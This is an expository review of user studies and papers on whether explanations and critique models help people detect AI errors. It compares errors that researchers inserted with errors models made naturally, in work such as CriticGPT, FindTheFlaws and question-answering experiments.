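Anthis and colleagues tested whether people's overall willingness to use a tool depends on which tasks it fails. Their 577 participants watched a tool try to produce ten diagrams from written prompts. The researchers had arranged for it to fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams and earn 50 cents whenever it succeeded. More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) and failures on hard ones (25 cents), though the researchers had expected easy failures to put people off more.

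This result somewhat favours simulation, because an error in the "wrong" place may matter less than expected. But the experiment included no explanations, and bidding for a tool is different from deciding whether a particular output is wrong. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones.

### Whether the errors follow a pattern

People who work with a system for a while may learn when it fails. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the inputs an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. To study how people learn this boundary, they used a game in which objects pass along an assembly line and an AI says whether each is defective. Participants could not tell on their own whether an object was defective. They could accept the AI's answer, which earned them 4 cents if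 it was right and lost them 16 if it was wrong, or have the computer work out the answer and neither gain nor lose money. Accepting therefore paid off only for objects on which the AI was right more than 80% of the time.

The researchers scripted the errors to follow rules. When the rule was simple, such as "the AI is wrong about small circles", participants gradually learned when to override the AI. One participant first distrusted only small red circles, then small blue ones as well, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. Participants scored lower when the rule had two parts ("red squares or small circles") or when the objects had more features.

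People also learned even if the AI was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects covered by the rule, as long as it was always right about the others. But when it was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the rule and 15% of those outside it, they hardly improved, and only about half their decisions were the best available. The payoffs may have added to the difficulty, because accepting an answer outside the rule, which was the right decision, now earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average. Bansal and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate systems can lead to different results when people work with them.

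They tested no explanations, but this matters for d(k) because an explanation can reveal a pattern. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which the researchers had "poisoned" the AIs with strict rules. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood this could lure the enemy elsewhere. Understanding a failure is very valuable when it follows a rule that fits in one sentence. A result from such a study may not carry over to a model whose errors follow no rule a person could state.

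People may also miss a real pattern in a model's errors. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), participants used one of three differently tuned AI assistants to look for stalled blood vessels in videos. When asked at the end if they knew what types of errors the assistant made, 72% disagreed or were unsure. Most thought it was equally likely to be wrong about stalled and flowing vessels, whichever version they had used. Telling people about the pattern can help. Across three studies with 225 participants, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that people corrected more of an AI's failures when they knew how well it performed on different groups of cases.

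Learning also complicates the formula. If participants pick up a pattern after ten trials, their responses to later errors depend on those earlier trials. Changing the mix q(k) therefore changes d(k) too, and reweighting the results afterwards can't fully correct for that change. Direct evidence on this is still scarce. *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 conference paper, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

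### How the error reads

A language model writes its mistakes as fluently as everything else, and its later sentences tend to build on earlier ones, including the wrong ones. An error that a researcher inserts afterwards can contradict the text around it. For example, if the researcher changes the total in a financial summary from 40 million to 60 million but leaves the reasoning alone, the figures in the explanation no longer add up to the answer. In the 2025 language-model experiment, people overrelied less when explanations contained inconsistencies, which suggests that they would use such a mismatch. If so, a study with inserted errors would overestimate how much explanations help with errors that are consistent throughout. Researchers could avoid this by rewriting the whole answer around the error, but then its fluency would depend on their own writing or that of another model.

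A researcher who invents errors can also accidentally reveal which advice is wrong by how confident it sounds. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a design for a fact-checking experiment that avoids this by showing each participant right and wrong advice at both high and low certainty. This design is also somewhat artificial, because a well-calibrated model is wrong less often when it is more certain. Confident wording may matter less than expected. Morrison and colleagues added "definitely" and "clearly" to some explanations and "might be" or "appears to be" to others, and found no effect on people's reliance on the advice.

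### Why people struggle to invent a model's errors

The ten design students who tried Jansen and Colombo's simulation tool had all worked with machine learning before, but they found it hard to imitate a model's mistakes. They preferred similar-item errors partly because they looked at the available labels rather than the type of error, and picked one that made sense to a person. One student felt it would be odd to give no answer, "because I know what it is".

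The students also relied on their own knowledge, in effect putting the errors where a person would have trouble. When coconut oil appeared in the video, 85% of the simulated predictions were wrong, compared with an average of 32% for the other ingredients. One student said they had never used coconut oil and weren't sure what it looked like. Students thought eggs and carrots would be easy for a model because of their distinctive shapes, and didn't consider that both come in many forms.

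Finally, the students gave higher confidence scores to right answers than to wrong ones, although a real model's confidence can be just as high when it is wrong. Some expected a model to detect its own mistakes and report them to the user.

Jansen and Colombo didn't run a real vision model on the same video, so they can't say how far the students' errors were from a model's. The ten students also made decisions on the spot, while a research team might spend months on a script. But more experienced people report similar problems. For *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2015) interviewed 20 researchers and designers, whose reported challenges included imitating faulty performance and keeping the simulated system's behaviour consistent. Jansen and Colombo suggest that designers could set the number of errors of each type in advance and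 let the software assign them at random. This would prevent the students' reluctance to name something unrelated from affecting the errors, but designers would still need to know how many errors of each type a real model makes.

### When the bias is small

A simulated result can still be accurate. The mix of errors adds no bias if it matches the mix in real use, or if explanations have the same effect on every kind of error. Otherwise, the bias from the mix is at most the share of errors that would have to change kind to make the study's mix realistic, multiplied by the gap between the largest and smallest d(k). For example, if half the errors would have to change kind but every d(k) is between +8 and +12 points, the mix can distort the result by at most 2 points.

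Invented errors are less likely to bias the direction of an effect than its size. If an explanation increases rejection for every kind of error that occurs in use, its average effect is positive regardless of how often each kind occurs. Researchers who simulate several kinds and report each one separately can therefore support the claim that explanations reduce overreliance without knowing those frequencies. But they still need to include the kinds that matter, and it is easy to leave out the plausible mistakes that explanations make more convincing.

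Scripting does not bias the measured effect if scripted explanations affect people in the same way as real ones. Using real explanations is the surest way to achieve this, but an imitation may sometimes be good enough. In the bird study, direct comparisons of correct and incorrect written descriptions showed no significant differences in reliance, unlike the comparisons for similar images. This is weak reassurance, because experts' reliance differed by 9 points when the advice was wrong, and a study of this size can't distinguish that from zero. A researcher who scripts text could still reasonably worry less about its exact content than one who scripts examples.

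Comparing two explanations is often safer than measuring the effect of one. If the invented errors inflate both effects by 10 points, the difference between them stays the same. The comparison is biased only if the errors inflate one effect more than the other, as they would if every inserted mistake were visible in a highlighted image but not in a written reason.

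## What happens when inserted and natural errors are compared directly?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from studies that tested the same critique tools on errors that people inserted and on errors that a model made by itself. These studies show how much the choice of errors can change the conclusions about a tool. Their results may not hold for explanations of why a model gave an output, because such explanations rarely tell people what is wrong with the output, as a critique does.

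### Bugs made by hand and bugs that someone had noticed

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on ratings that paid contractors give to its answers, and contractors miss mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI built to help the contractors catch these mistakes. Given a question and ChatGPT's answer, CriticGPT quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with them. The researchers tested it mainly on answers that were at least half Python code.

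To get known bugs, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's code and describe each as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked the contractors to run a critic model on the edited code and check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critic models and for the research team.

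The second set of bugs came from ChatGPT's programming answers. During ordinary rating, a contractor had given each of these answers a low score and pointed out a clear problem. Nobody had altered the answers, so the bugs were real errors.

Contractors then reviewed code from both sets without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on a typical review. Raters compared four critiques of the same answer at a time, without knowing who or what wrote them, and were given a description of the known bug. They preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons on the real bugs.

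### What else differed between the two sets

The two percentages are fairly comparable as measurements, because both come from raters' overall preference between a model's critique and a contractor's, and the contractors came from the same pool. The paper gives the first figure only as "more than 80%", without a margin of error. But the bugs differed in other ways besides their origin. McAleese and colleagues report that the inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average, and that their distribution was "quite different" from that of a language model's natural errors.

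Difficulty alone could produce much of the gap. If a human reviewer misses a serious bug and the critic finds it, a rater who has just read a description of that bug will probably prefer the critic. The critic had also learned mostly from inserted bugs, so the test set of inserted bugs resembled its training data more closely. But contractors had tried to choose bugs that a critic sometimes missed, which should have reduced the critic's advantage.

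The real bugs were also a selected set, because someone had already noticed every one of them. Suppose a model's bugs come in two equally common kinds, easy ones that any reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing and hard ones that any reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing. A reviewer who looked at all of them would notice half. But 80% of the bugs that a first reviewer noticed would be easy ones, so a second reviewer would notice 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of those. Human reviewers look better on such a set than they would on all the model's bugs, and a critic's advantage over them may look smaller. The researchers narrowed the set further by keeping only cases for which the contractor had written a good description of the bug.

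People do overlook real errors. OpenAI ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When the critic claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique available, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The difference doesn't cleanly measure how much critiques help, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to. A test set made from contractors' complaints leaves out the errors they overlook.

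In McAleese and colleagues' results, how far the critic outperformed people depended on the test set, but this doesn't show that the critic did better because the bugs were artificial. To test that explanation, researchers would need inserted and real bugs of similar difficulty and severity, from similar programs.

The researchers could partly test one rival explanation, which is that edited code might contain some giveaway unrelated to the bug, such as a change in style. They trained models to tell edited code from unedited code, and small models struggled while larger ones did better. This makes a crude giveaway unlikely, although a large model or an attentive programmer might still notice a subtle one.

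### A critic that learned what inserted bugs look like

OpenAI first trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning, rewarding critiques that contractors would probably rate highly. It then added a search at the time of use, which made the model quote and comment on more passages and picked the best of 28 candidate critiques. McAleese and colleagues also report results without this search, in which the ranking of two models seems to reverse between inserted and natural errors.

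On inserted bugs, the critic trained only by reinforcement learning clearly outperformed ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write critiques. Raters preferred its critiques, and it missed fewer bugs. The researchers roughly extrapolated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many. But on real bugs, the critic could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT.

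However, the measure changed along with the bugs. For inserted bugs, the researchers mainly checked whether a critique mentioned one particular bug, while for real bugs they mainly checked whether it left out any clear and severe problem. A critic that makes a few careful comments could do well on the first measure and badly on the second, even on the same code. McAleese and colleagues describe the critic as cautious, since it made fewer false claims but missed more problems.

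ChatGPT had also received more training than the critic. When the researchers compared the critic with a version of ChatGPT trained on a more similar scale, the critic found more of the problems on real bugs and made fewer false claims. The reversal was therefore at least partly due to the difference in training.

The error set still had some influence. The researchers observed that the critic had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A mismatched error mix can therefore also affect training, not just the test. A team that both trains and evaluates an aid on inserted errors could easily miss this problem, because the test would contain too few errors of those types.

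Inserted errors can apparently be useful for training a tool even when they give a distorted picture of how well it works. In an automated evaluation, critics trained only on unedited code did much worse on both sets. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agreed with one another less often when they had no known bug to refer to.

### Three answers to the same question

In an earlier OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) matched the material more closely. They used questions about a long passage, such as a request to summarise one character's part in a story. For each question, they collected a model's answer, an honest answer by a person, and a second answer by the same person with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Six other people then each looked for flaws in one answer, so that each answer was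 checked once without help and once with up to eight critiques written by a model.

With critiques, people found more flaws in all three kinds of answer:

| Source of the answer | What the researchers counted | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers in which a person reported any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Person trying to mislead | Intended flaws that people found | 27% | 45% |

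The honest human answers followed the same pattern, so the direction of the effect didn't depend on where the answer came from. This is some reassurance for studies that use inserted errors. The gains of 24 and 18 percentage points are harder to compare, because reporting any flaw, even a trivial one, is much easier than finding a specific flaw that somebody has hidden.

It is also harder to tell whether the reported flaws in the model's answers were genuine, since people who see eight critiques might accept some bad ones. For the misleading answers, the researchers could ask the person who had written the answer. That person judged 71% of the critiques valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't, so people weren't reporting more flaws by becoming less careful. Inserted errors have a practical advantage here, because the person who inserted them knows what is wrong and can say whether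 someone else has found it.

One randomly chosen example shows how different the errors can be. The question was what happened to a girl called Yafa in the winter of 1990, when soldiers came to take her father. The misleading answer replaced "father" with "mother", while the model's own answer was that Yafa had been afraid the soldiers would take her candy. For the misleading answer, the person with help used a model critique explaining that the soldiers had taken the father, but the only critique they used for the model's own answer was "The answer is incorrect."

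A single example can't establish a pattern, but there is a plausible reason to expect one. The same model wrote both the answers and the critiques, so if it had misunderstood a passage, it might misunderstand it again when reviewing its answer. This problem doesn't arise when a person inserts a mistake deliberately. Similarly, a model's explanation may repeat the misunderstanding behind its wrong answer. However, Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise.

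### Finding a flaw and choosing the right answer

In both studies, critiques by models helped people find flaws much more than they helped people choose between two answers.

McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming problems many times each, until one solution passed the problem's tests and another failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was which, and couldn't run the code. An early version of the critic gave them no significant help. The errors were real, and tests had identified them, so the sample didn't depend on a person noticing them. But it was biased in another way, because the researchers looked for problems so hard that ChatGPT rarely solved them. They suspect that a critic with one attempt had little chance of finding bugs in solutions that had taken so many attempts to produce.

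Saunders and colleagues had also started by asking people to compare two answers, using the combined judgment of five people as the standard. Human-written critiques made a single person's choices significantly more accurate, while the improvements from model-written critiques were small and could have been due to chance. The researchers then moved on to flaw-finding because effects were easier to detect there.

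Helping people list more flaws in an answer may not change whether they accept it, especially if most of the extra flaws are minor, as they were in Saunders and colleagues' experiment. A study that used real errors instead of inserted ones but still counted only the flaws people found would not show whether the help changed their reliance on the answers.

### How the error was inserted

OpenAI's inserted bugs were harder for people than the real ones, but contractors had made them that way on purpose. With another procedure, the order can change. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, published five datasets of worked answers with known errors in March 2025, and the errors came about in several ways:

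- Modified TheoremQA has 95 problems from mathematics, science and finance. GPT-4 corrupted an expert's solution to each, and the researchers checked and revised the result.
- GPQA Diamond Plus has 191 advanced science questions that passed review. GPT-4 drafted arguments for wrong answers, and experts rewrote most of them to be more deceptive.
- Python650 has 648 programs. GPT-4 put a subtle bug into about half of them, and the researchers kept only bugs that GPT-4 then failed to notice.
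- Adversarial MedQA has 319 medical exam questions with GPT-4's own answers. The errors are real, but the researchers chose the questions so that 80% of the answers would be wrong.
- CELS has 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The researchers told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to argue for each of two opposite answers, so half the arguments defend the worse answer because someone asked for it.

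The first three contain inserted errors and the fourth contains real ones. CELS falls in between, because the models generated the false statements themselves but often had no truthful argument available.

Recchia and colleagues then used five language models from late 2024 and early 2025 as reviewers. More recent models would probably score higher, so the differences between datasets are more informative than the scores themselves. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of flawed answers that the model recognised as flawed, and the second is the percentage of correct answers that it accepted. (CELS is missing because its scores are for single sentences.)

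| Reviewer | Adversarial MedQA (real errors) | GPQA Diamond Plus (inserted) | Modified TheoremQA (inserted) | Python650 (inserted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56 / 94 | 96 / 38 | 94 / 53 | 90 / 60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79 / 95 | 92 / 58 | 95 / 68 | 93 / 81 |
| GPT-4o | 48 / 98 | 75 / 66 | 82 / 71 | 58 / 82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24 / 100 | 68 / 54 | 85 / 65 | 64 / 71 |
| o3-mini | 78 / 100 | 96 / 55 | 99 / 77 | 98 / 97 |

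All five models recognised a smaller share of the flawed answers in Adversarial MedQA, where the errors are real, than in any set with inserted errors, but they also accepted a much larger share of the correct answers there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 96% of the flawed answers in GPQA Diamond Plus partly because it called most answers flawed, including 62% of the correct ones. When these two shares are averaged, every model did better on Adversarial MedQA than on GPQA Diamond Plus, though for Llama the difference was tiny. The comparison with the other two sets varies by model.

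A user study could go wrong in the same way. If an explanation makes people more suspicious of every answer, they will reject more wrong answers without getting better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

Reviewers recognised a far larger share of the errors in Python650 than in Adversarial MedQA. Two programmers independently checked each Python650 program, and one recognised 98% of the programs that the other had judged faulty. Bugs that GPT-4 had missed were evidently easy for programmers to spot. In Adversarial MedQA, outside clinicians recognised only 44% of the flawed answers.

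GPT-4's mistakes also seem to have persuaded one of the doctors who prepared the medical dataset. This doctor saw GPT-4's reasoning with every question and agreed with its choice on 69% of the first 149. The researchers then revealed that the model was right on only about 20% of the questions, and the doctor's agreement fell to 58% on the rest. Other clinicians who prepared the dataset agreed with the model on 54% of questions both before and after the warning. Some of these agreements may not be mistakes. On 97 questions, neither of the two assigned clinicians chose the official answer, and the official answers followed American practice while many of the clinicians worked in Britain.

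The comparison rules out any general rule that inserted errors are harder, or easier, to catch than real ones. OpenAI's contractors and the Python650 team both set out to make subtle bugs that a model would miss. Many human reviewers missed the contractors' bugs, but almost none missed the Python650 bugs. These results don't justify concluding that real errors fool people and inserted ones don't, because the tasks also differ. Programmers can test a program, but a clinician can't test a diagnosis on paper, and doctors often disagree.

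### Artificial faults in software testing

Software testing researchers have worked on a similar problem for more than twenty years. They want to know how good a program's tests are, which depends on how many real faults the tests would detect, but nobody has a list of those faults. Collections of past bugs help, but Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) point out in *Defects4J* that real bugs are hard to extract and reproduce. Researchers therefore often insert faults by hand or use mutants, which are copies of the program with one small, automatically generated change.

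*Lecture 2*, the notes for a university class on the subject, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Changing "a < b" to "a > b" makes a mutant that returns the larger number, which a test with 1 and 2 detects. Changing "<" to "<=" makes a mutant that no test can detect, because the function still returns the smaller number. Errors inserted in AI outputs can also leave the result correct. In Modified TheoremQA, four of the corrupted solutions happened to reach the correct answer.

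Andrews (2005) compared real faults with two kinds of artificial ones, mutants and faults inserted by hand. The mutants resembled real faults, but the handmade faults seemed harder to detect. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) notes that a researcher who used handmade faults could therefore underestimate how well a set of tests detects real ones. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted by hand were also harder to find than the real ones.

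The best-known study of mutants is *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014). They used 357 real faults from five open-source applications totaling 321,000 lines of code. Test sets that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, and this held independently of code coverage (how much of the program the tests run). Just and colleagues also reported inherent limitations of mutants.

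Later work made the result look less secure. A larger set of tests usually detects more mutants and more real faults simply because it contains more tests. According to *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), Papadakis and colleagues studied a large collection of faults and found only weak correlations between mutant detection and real fault detection after controlling for the number of tests.

A version of this objection applies to people. If participants who catch more inserted errors also catch more real ones, they may just be more careful than the others. The correlation would then be weak evidence that an explanation that helps people catch one kind of error also helps them catch the other. To test that, researchers have to give the explanation to some participants and not others, and show both groups both kinds of error.

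Findings about mutants only partly apply to studies with people. A program's tests normally give the same result however many faults came before, whereas participants who have just seen three absurd errors may become suspicious of the next output. A well-written justification can also sway a participant but not a test, and studies of explanations have to measure this kind of persuasion. Finally, a computer can run the same tests on thousands of mutants overnight, so researchers can make many kinds and discard the unhelpful ones, but a participant in a user study may see only a few errors in an hour.

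## Do explanations help people catch a model's real mistakes?

Researchers have tested explanations on real mistakes made by trained models. In most of these experiments, explanations did little to improve people's accuracy, and in some they made people more willing to accept wrong outputs. The clearest exception is a study of question answering.

### Errors drawn at random

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, left the choice of errors to chance. They trained one classifier to predict whether a person in US census data had a high income, and another to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. For each participant, they then drew 50 cases at random. The income model was right about 84% of the time and the reoffending model about 69%, so a participant saw roughly 8 errors by the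 first or 15 by the second. (Each of the two possible answers was right in half the cases, and the researchers had to rebalance the income data to get this, so even these samples differed a little from what a deployed model would face.)

For each model, 50 people worked without AI, 50 saw only its predictions, and 50 saw its predictions with an explanation. The explanation was an anchor, a rule that determines the model's prediction regardless of the other facts of the case. For example, a rule might be that if a defendant has no prior offences, the model predicts they will not reoffend. After each case, participants learned whether they had been right.

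The income predictions made people more accurate, but adding the rule made no significant further difference. For reoffending, neither the predictions nor the rules had a detectable effect. Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they recognised some of the errors. The researchers found no sign that the rules changed how often people followed the predictions or how well they told right ones from wrong ones. They had planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so the rules may have had a small effect that the study missed.

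People who had both predictions and rules clearly did better on the income task than people with no AI. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without a third group, which saw only the predictions, researchers would have credited the explanations with an improvement that the predictions produced without them.

### A model about as good as the people using it

Earlier experiments often reported that explanations improve decisions, but in most of them the model was much more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the model did so 87% of the time, and people with the model's help reached 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such a model more often will raise their score, whether or not they understand its reasoning.

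To avoid this, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose items on which the model was about as accurate as people. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from before the era of chatbots, to classify reviews as positive or negative, and picked 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews that were unambiguous. In each set the model classified 42 correctly, and its 8 errors were split evenly between positive and negative reviews. For a harder task they took 20 logic questions from a Law School Admission Test (LSAT) preparation book, and a version of the model trained on such questions answered 13 correctly.

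The answers were therefore the model's own, but the researchers had selected the reviews. Some participants saw the words that had counted most towards the model's answer, as estimated by the standard method LIME, while others saw phrases that one of the researchers had picked. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so a researcher condensed the book's explanation of each right answer and wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option in the same tone. Participants therefore read an argument written by a person, not generated from the model, when RoBERTa chose a wrong option.

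About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. They learned after each item whether they had been right. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. In all three tasks, people with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations to the confidence score did not detectably improve their accuracy. Phrases chosen by a researcher helped no more than computed ones.

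These averages combine two opposite effects. With beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer raised people's accuracy when the answer was right and lowered their accuracy when it was wrong. But with book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong.

The difference between the beer and book results is informative because the two tasks had the same kind of model, the same method of explanation and the same number of errors. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the difference came from which reviews the model got wrong. Most people working alone could correctly judge the book reviews that the model got wrong, so participants saw it make obvious mistakes and may have learned to distrust it. One participant said they stopped taking its advice after getting two answers wrong. The reviews differed in other ways too, so this account is only plausible.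 But it fits the idea that an explanation's effect depends on the kind of error, and it is based on errors the model really made.

The study also shows why it is hard to improve on a confidence score. In each set of reviews, seven of the model's eight errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident, so low confidence was already a good guide to where to take more care. The researchers tried to improve on this by showing the case for both answers whenever confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the model less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, since they still had to work out the right answer themselves. A scripted AI has no confidence of its own, so a study that uses one and shows no confidence score can't compare explanations with the simplest alternative.

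### Answers with a source attached

González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) reported results more favourable to explanations in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*. They used a model that searches Wikipedia for relevant passages and picks out a short answer. The questions were ones people had typed into Google. Each participant accepted or rejected 40 answers, gaining 15 cents for each right answer they accepted and losing 15 cents for each wrong one they accepted.

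There were seven groups of 75 people. Five heard the answers through a synthetic voice, as they would from a voice assistant:

- one heard only the answer
- one also heard the model's confidence
- one heard the Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer
- one heard the whole passage
- one heard a single-sentence summary that the researchers had written by hand, because the model couldn't produce one

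The other two groups read either the sentence or the passage on a screen. All the groups with explanations also got the model's confidence and the title of the article.

Among people who listened, all three explanations led to better decisions than confidence alone, and the single sentence worked best. On a screen, the longer passage worked better, probably because people can skim and reread text. Everyone who used a screen had an explanation, so the study can't show whether reading one helps.

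The results were again mixed. The extracted and hand-written explanations improved decisions overall but frequently misled people into accepting wrong answers. The improvement can't come from greater agreement alone, because the researchers had chosen questions on which the model was right exactly half the time. If people accept a fraction a of the right answers and a fraction b of the wrong ones, their accuracy is ½a + ½(1 − b), or ½ + ½(a − b), so it rises only if the gap a − b increases. An explanation that made people accept 10 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers would leave accuracy unchanged, whereas with a model that is right 84% of the time it would raise accuracy by almost 7 points.

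The choice of questions may still have made the explanations seem more helpful than they are. González and colleagues didn't edit the model's answers, but besides ambiguous questions, they removed those on which the model was right but its explanation failed to justify the answer. Participants could therefore reject every answer that the Wikipedia text didn't support without rejecting a right one. Suppose that one in ten of the model's right answers normally comes with an irrelevant passage. People who followed the same rule would then reject 10% of the right answers.

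### Whether people can check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a simple theory to account for these mixed findings. They argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the answer is correct. Their test of success is whether people and the model together outperform either one alone.

Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze, where checking a path is much quicker than finding one. Similarly, a Wikipedia sentence that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace is enough to check an answer about where he was born. But highlighted words in a film review don't settle whether the review is positive. A review may praise the special effects at length and then conclude that the film was terrible, so highlighting the praise gives a believable reason for a wrong answer. People also sometimes reject a correct answer because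 the model's reason for it is bad. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant, because an explanation unrelated to the model's computation still helps if it lets people check the answer.

They classify 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, including both of Alufaisan and colleagues' tasks, the explanations didn't let people verify the model's answers, and the person and model together didn't outperform the better of the two alone. In three more, including the reviews and LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' study, the person and model together did outperform either alone, but didn't need the explanations to do so. In the remaining five, including González and colleagues' study and the scripted maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the explanations let people verify the answers, and the two together outperformed either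 alone.

There are reasons to be careful with this pattern. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were already known. In González and colleagues' study, outperforming both partners wasn't hard, because the model was right only half the time and no group answered the questions unaided.

The successful and failed studies differ in their tasks as well as their explanations. The five successes were all on mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, while many of the failures were on predictions such as whether someone will reoffend. If two defendants have identical records and only one reoffends, no explanation based on those records could help a person work out which prediction to reject. Fok and Weld accept that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation, so explanations may have failed in these studies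 because of the task. The maze experiments are better evidence on whether it matters how easy an explanation is to check, because the researchers varied this while keeping the task the same.

Cases like the two defendants also raise a problem for the usual definition of overreliance. Someone who accepts the same prediction for both has relied appropriately on the model in one case and overrelied in the other, although they had no way to tell the cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the person had good reason to expect the model to do better than they would. By this standard, participants in the reoffending task acted reasonably when they accepted some of the wrong predictions.

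### When everything needed to check was on the page

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) further challenges the theory. Participants read a passage of about 150 words, a question about it and an answer, and decided whether the answer was right. They could always see the passage, so they could check any answer with or without an explanation.

Most of the answers came from BERT, a language model that answers a question by picking out part of a passage. The researchers ran it on the validation set of a standard question-answering dataset and found 364 questions on which it scored zero, meaning that its answer shared no words with the reference answer. They read through these and removed unsuitable ones, such as politically sensitive questions and those BERT had answered correctly despite the score. Half of the study's 40 questions came from these failures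 and half from BERT's successes. The errors were real, but they didn't include near misses, such as an answer that names the right person but includes extra words. BERT's error rate was also much higher than in normal use, because the researchers chose the questions so that half the answers would be wrong.

One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The title in the passage is Khagan, but the passage also includes the a statement that he was "posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty", and BERT wrongly answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty".

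The researchers first asked 40 people to answer questions from this pool and explain their answers, either by highlighting the passage or in writing. Of the 82 written explanations, 60 only quoted or paraphrased the passage. Only six explained anything further, for example why a different figure in the text was not the answer. In another nine, the writer had misunderstood the text and defended a wrong answer.

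In the main study, 136 other people, in nine groups of about 15, each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Five groups saw one set of eight questions, with different highlights or none, and four groups saw another set, with different explanatory texts or none. Two of the machine explanations were computed from BERT itself, by methods called integrated gradients and conservative LRP, and showed the 15 words that had counted most. The two groups shown human explanations judged answers that also came from people, though the researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI. The wrong answers these two groups saw were honest mistakes by people, so their results don't show how anyone responds to a model's errors.

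ChatGPT received the passage, the question and BERT's answer, with an instruction to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. It had no access to BERT's computation, so its explanations couldn't be faithful to how BERT reached its answers.

| Explanation | Source of the answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| *First set of questions* | | |
| None | BERT | 79% |
| Answer marked in the passage | BERT | 72% |
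| Highlights by integrated gradients | BERT | 81% |
| Highlights by conservative LRP | BERT | 73% |
| Highlights by people | People | 72% |
| *Second set of questions* | | |
| None | BERT | 73% |
| Sentence from the passage | BERT | 68% |
| Text by ChatGPT | BERT | 68% |
| Text by people | People | 77% |

None of the explanations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, in either set. The groups were small, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed the small effects typical in this field. Accuracy depended far more on whether the model's answer was right. Across all nine groups, participants accepted 95% of the right answers but rejected only 52% of the wrong ones. The researchers reported these two figures only for the groups combined, so the results don't show which explanations helped or harmed people when the answer was wrong.

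Participants found human highlights much more helpful than integrated gradients highlights, which also took them longer to use. Yet the integrated gradients group had the highest share of correct judgments, though it was barely ahead of the group with no highlights. The researchers speculate that confusing highlights made people check the passage more carefully.

Participants who trusted the AI less were also more accurate. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.38 with trust, −0.25 with satisfaction and −0.26 with perceived helpfulness. The researchers warn that the 50% error rate may account for this, because a suspicious person will often be right when half the answers are wrong. With a more accurate model, the same suspicion might cause more wrong judgments than it prevented. Noticing mistakes may also have lowered trust, since participants rated their trust only after judging all eight answers,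 four of which were wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that telling people to be suspicious would make them more accurate.

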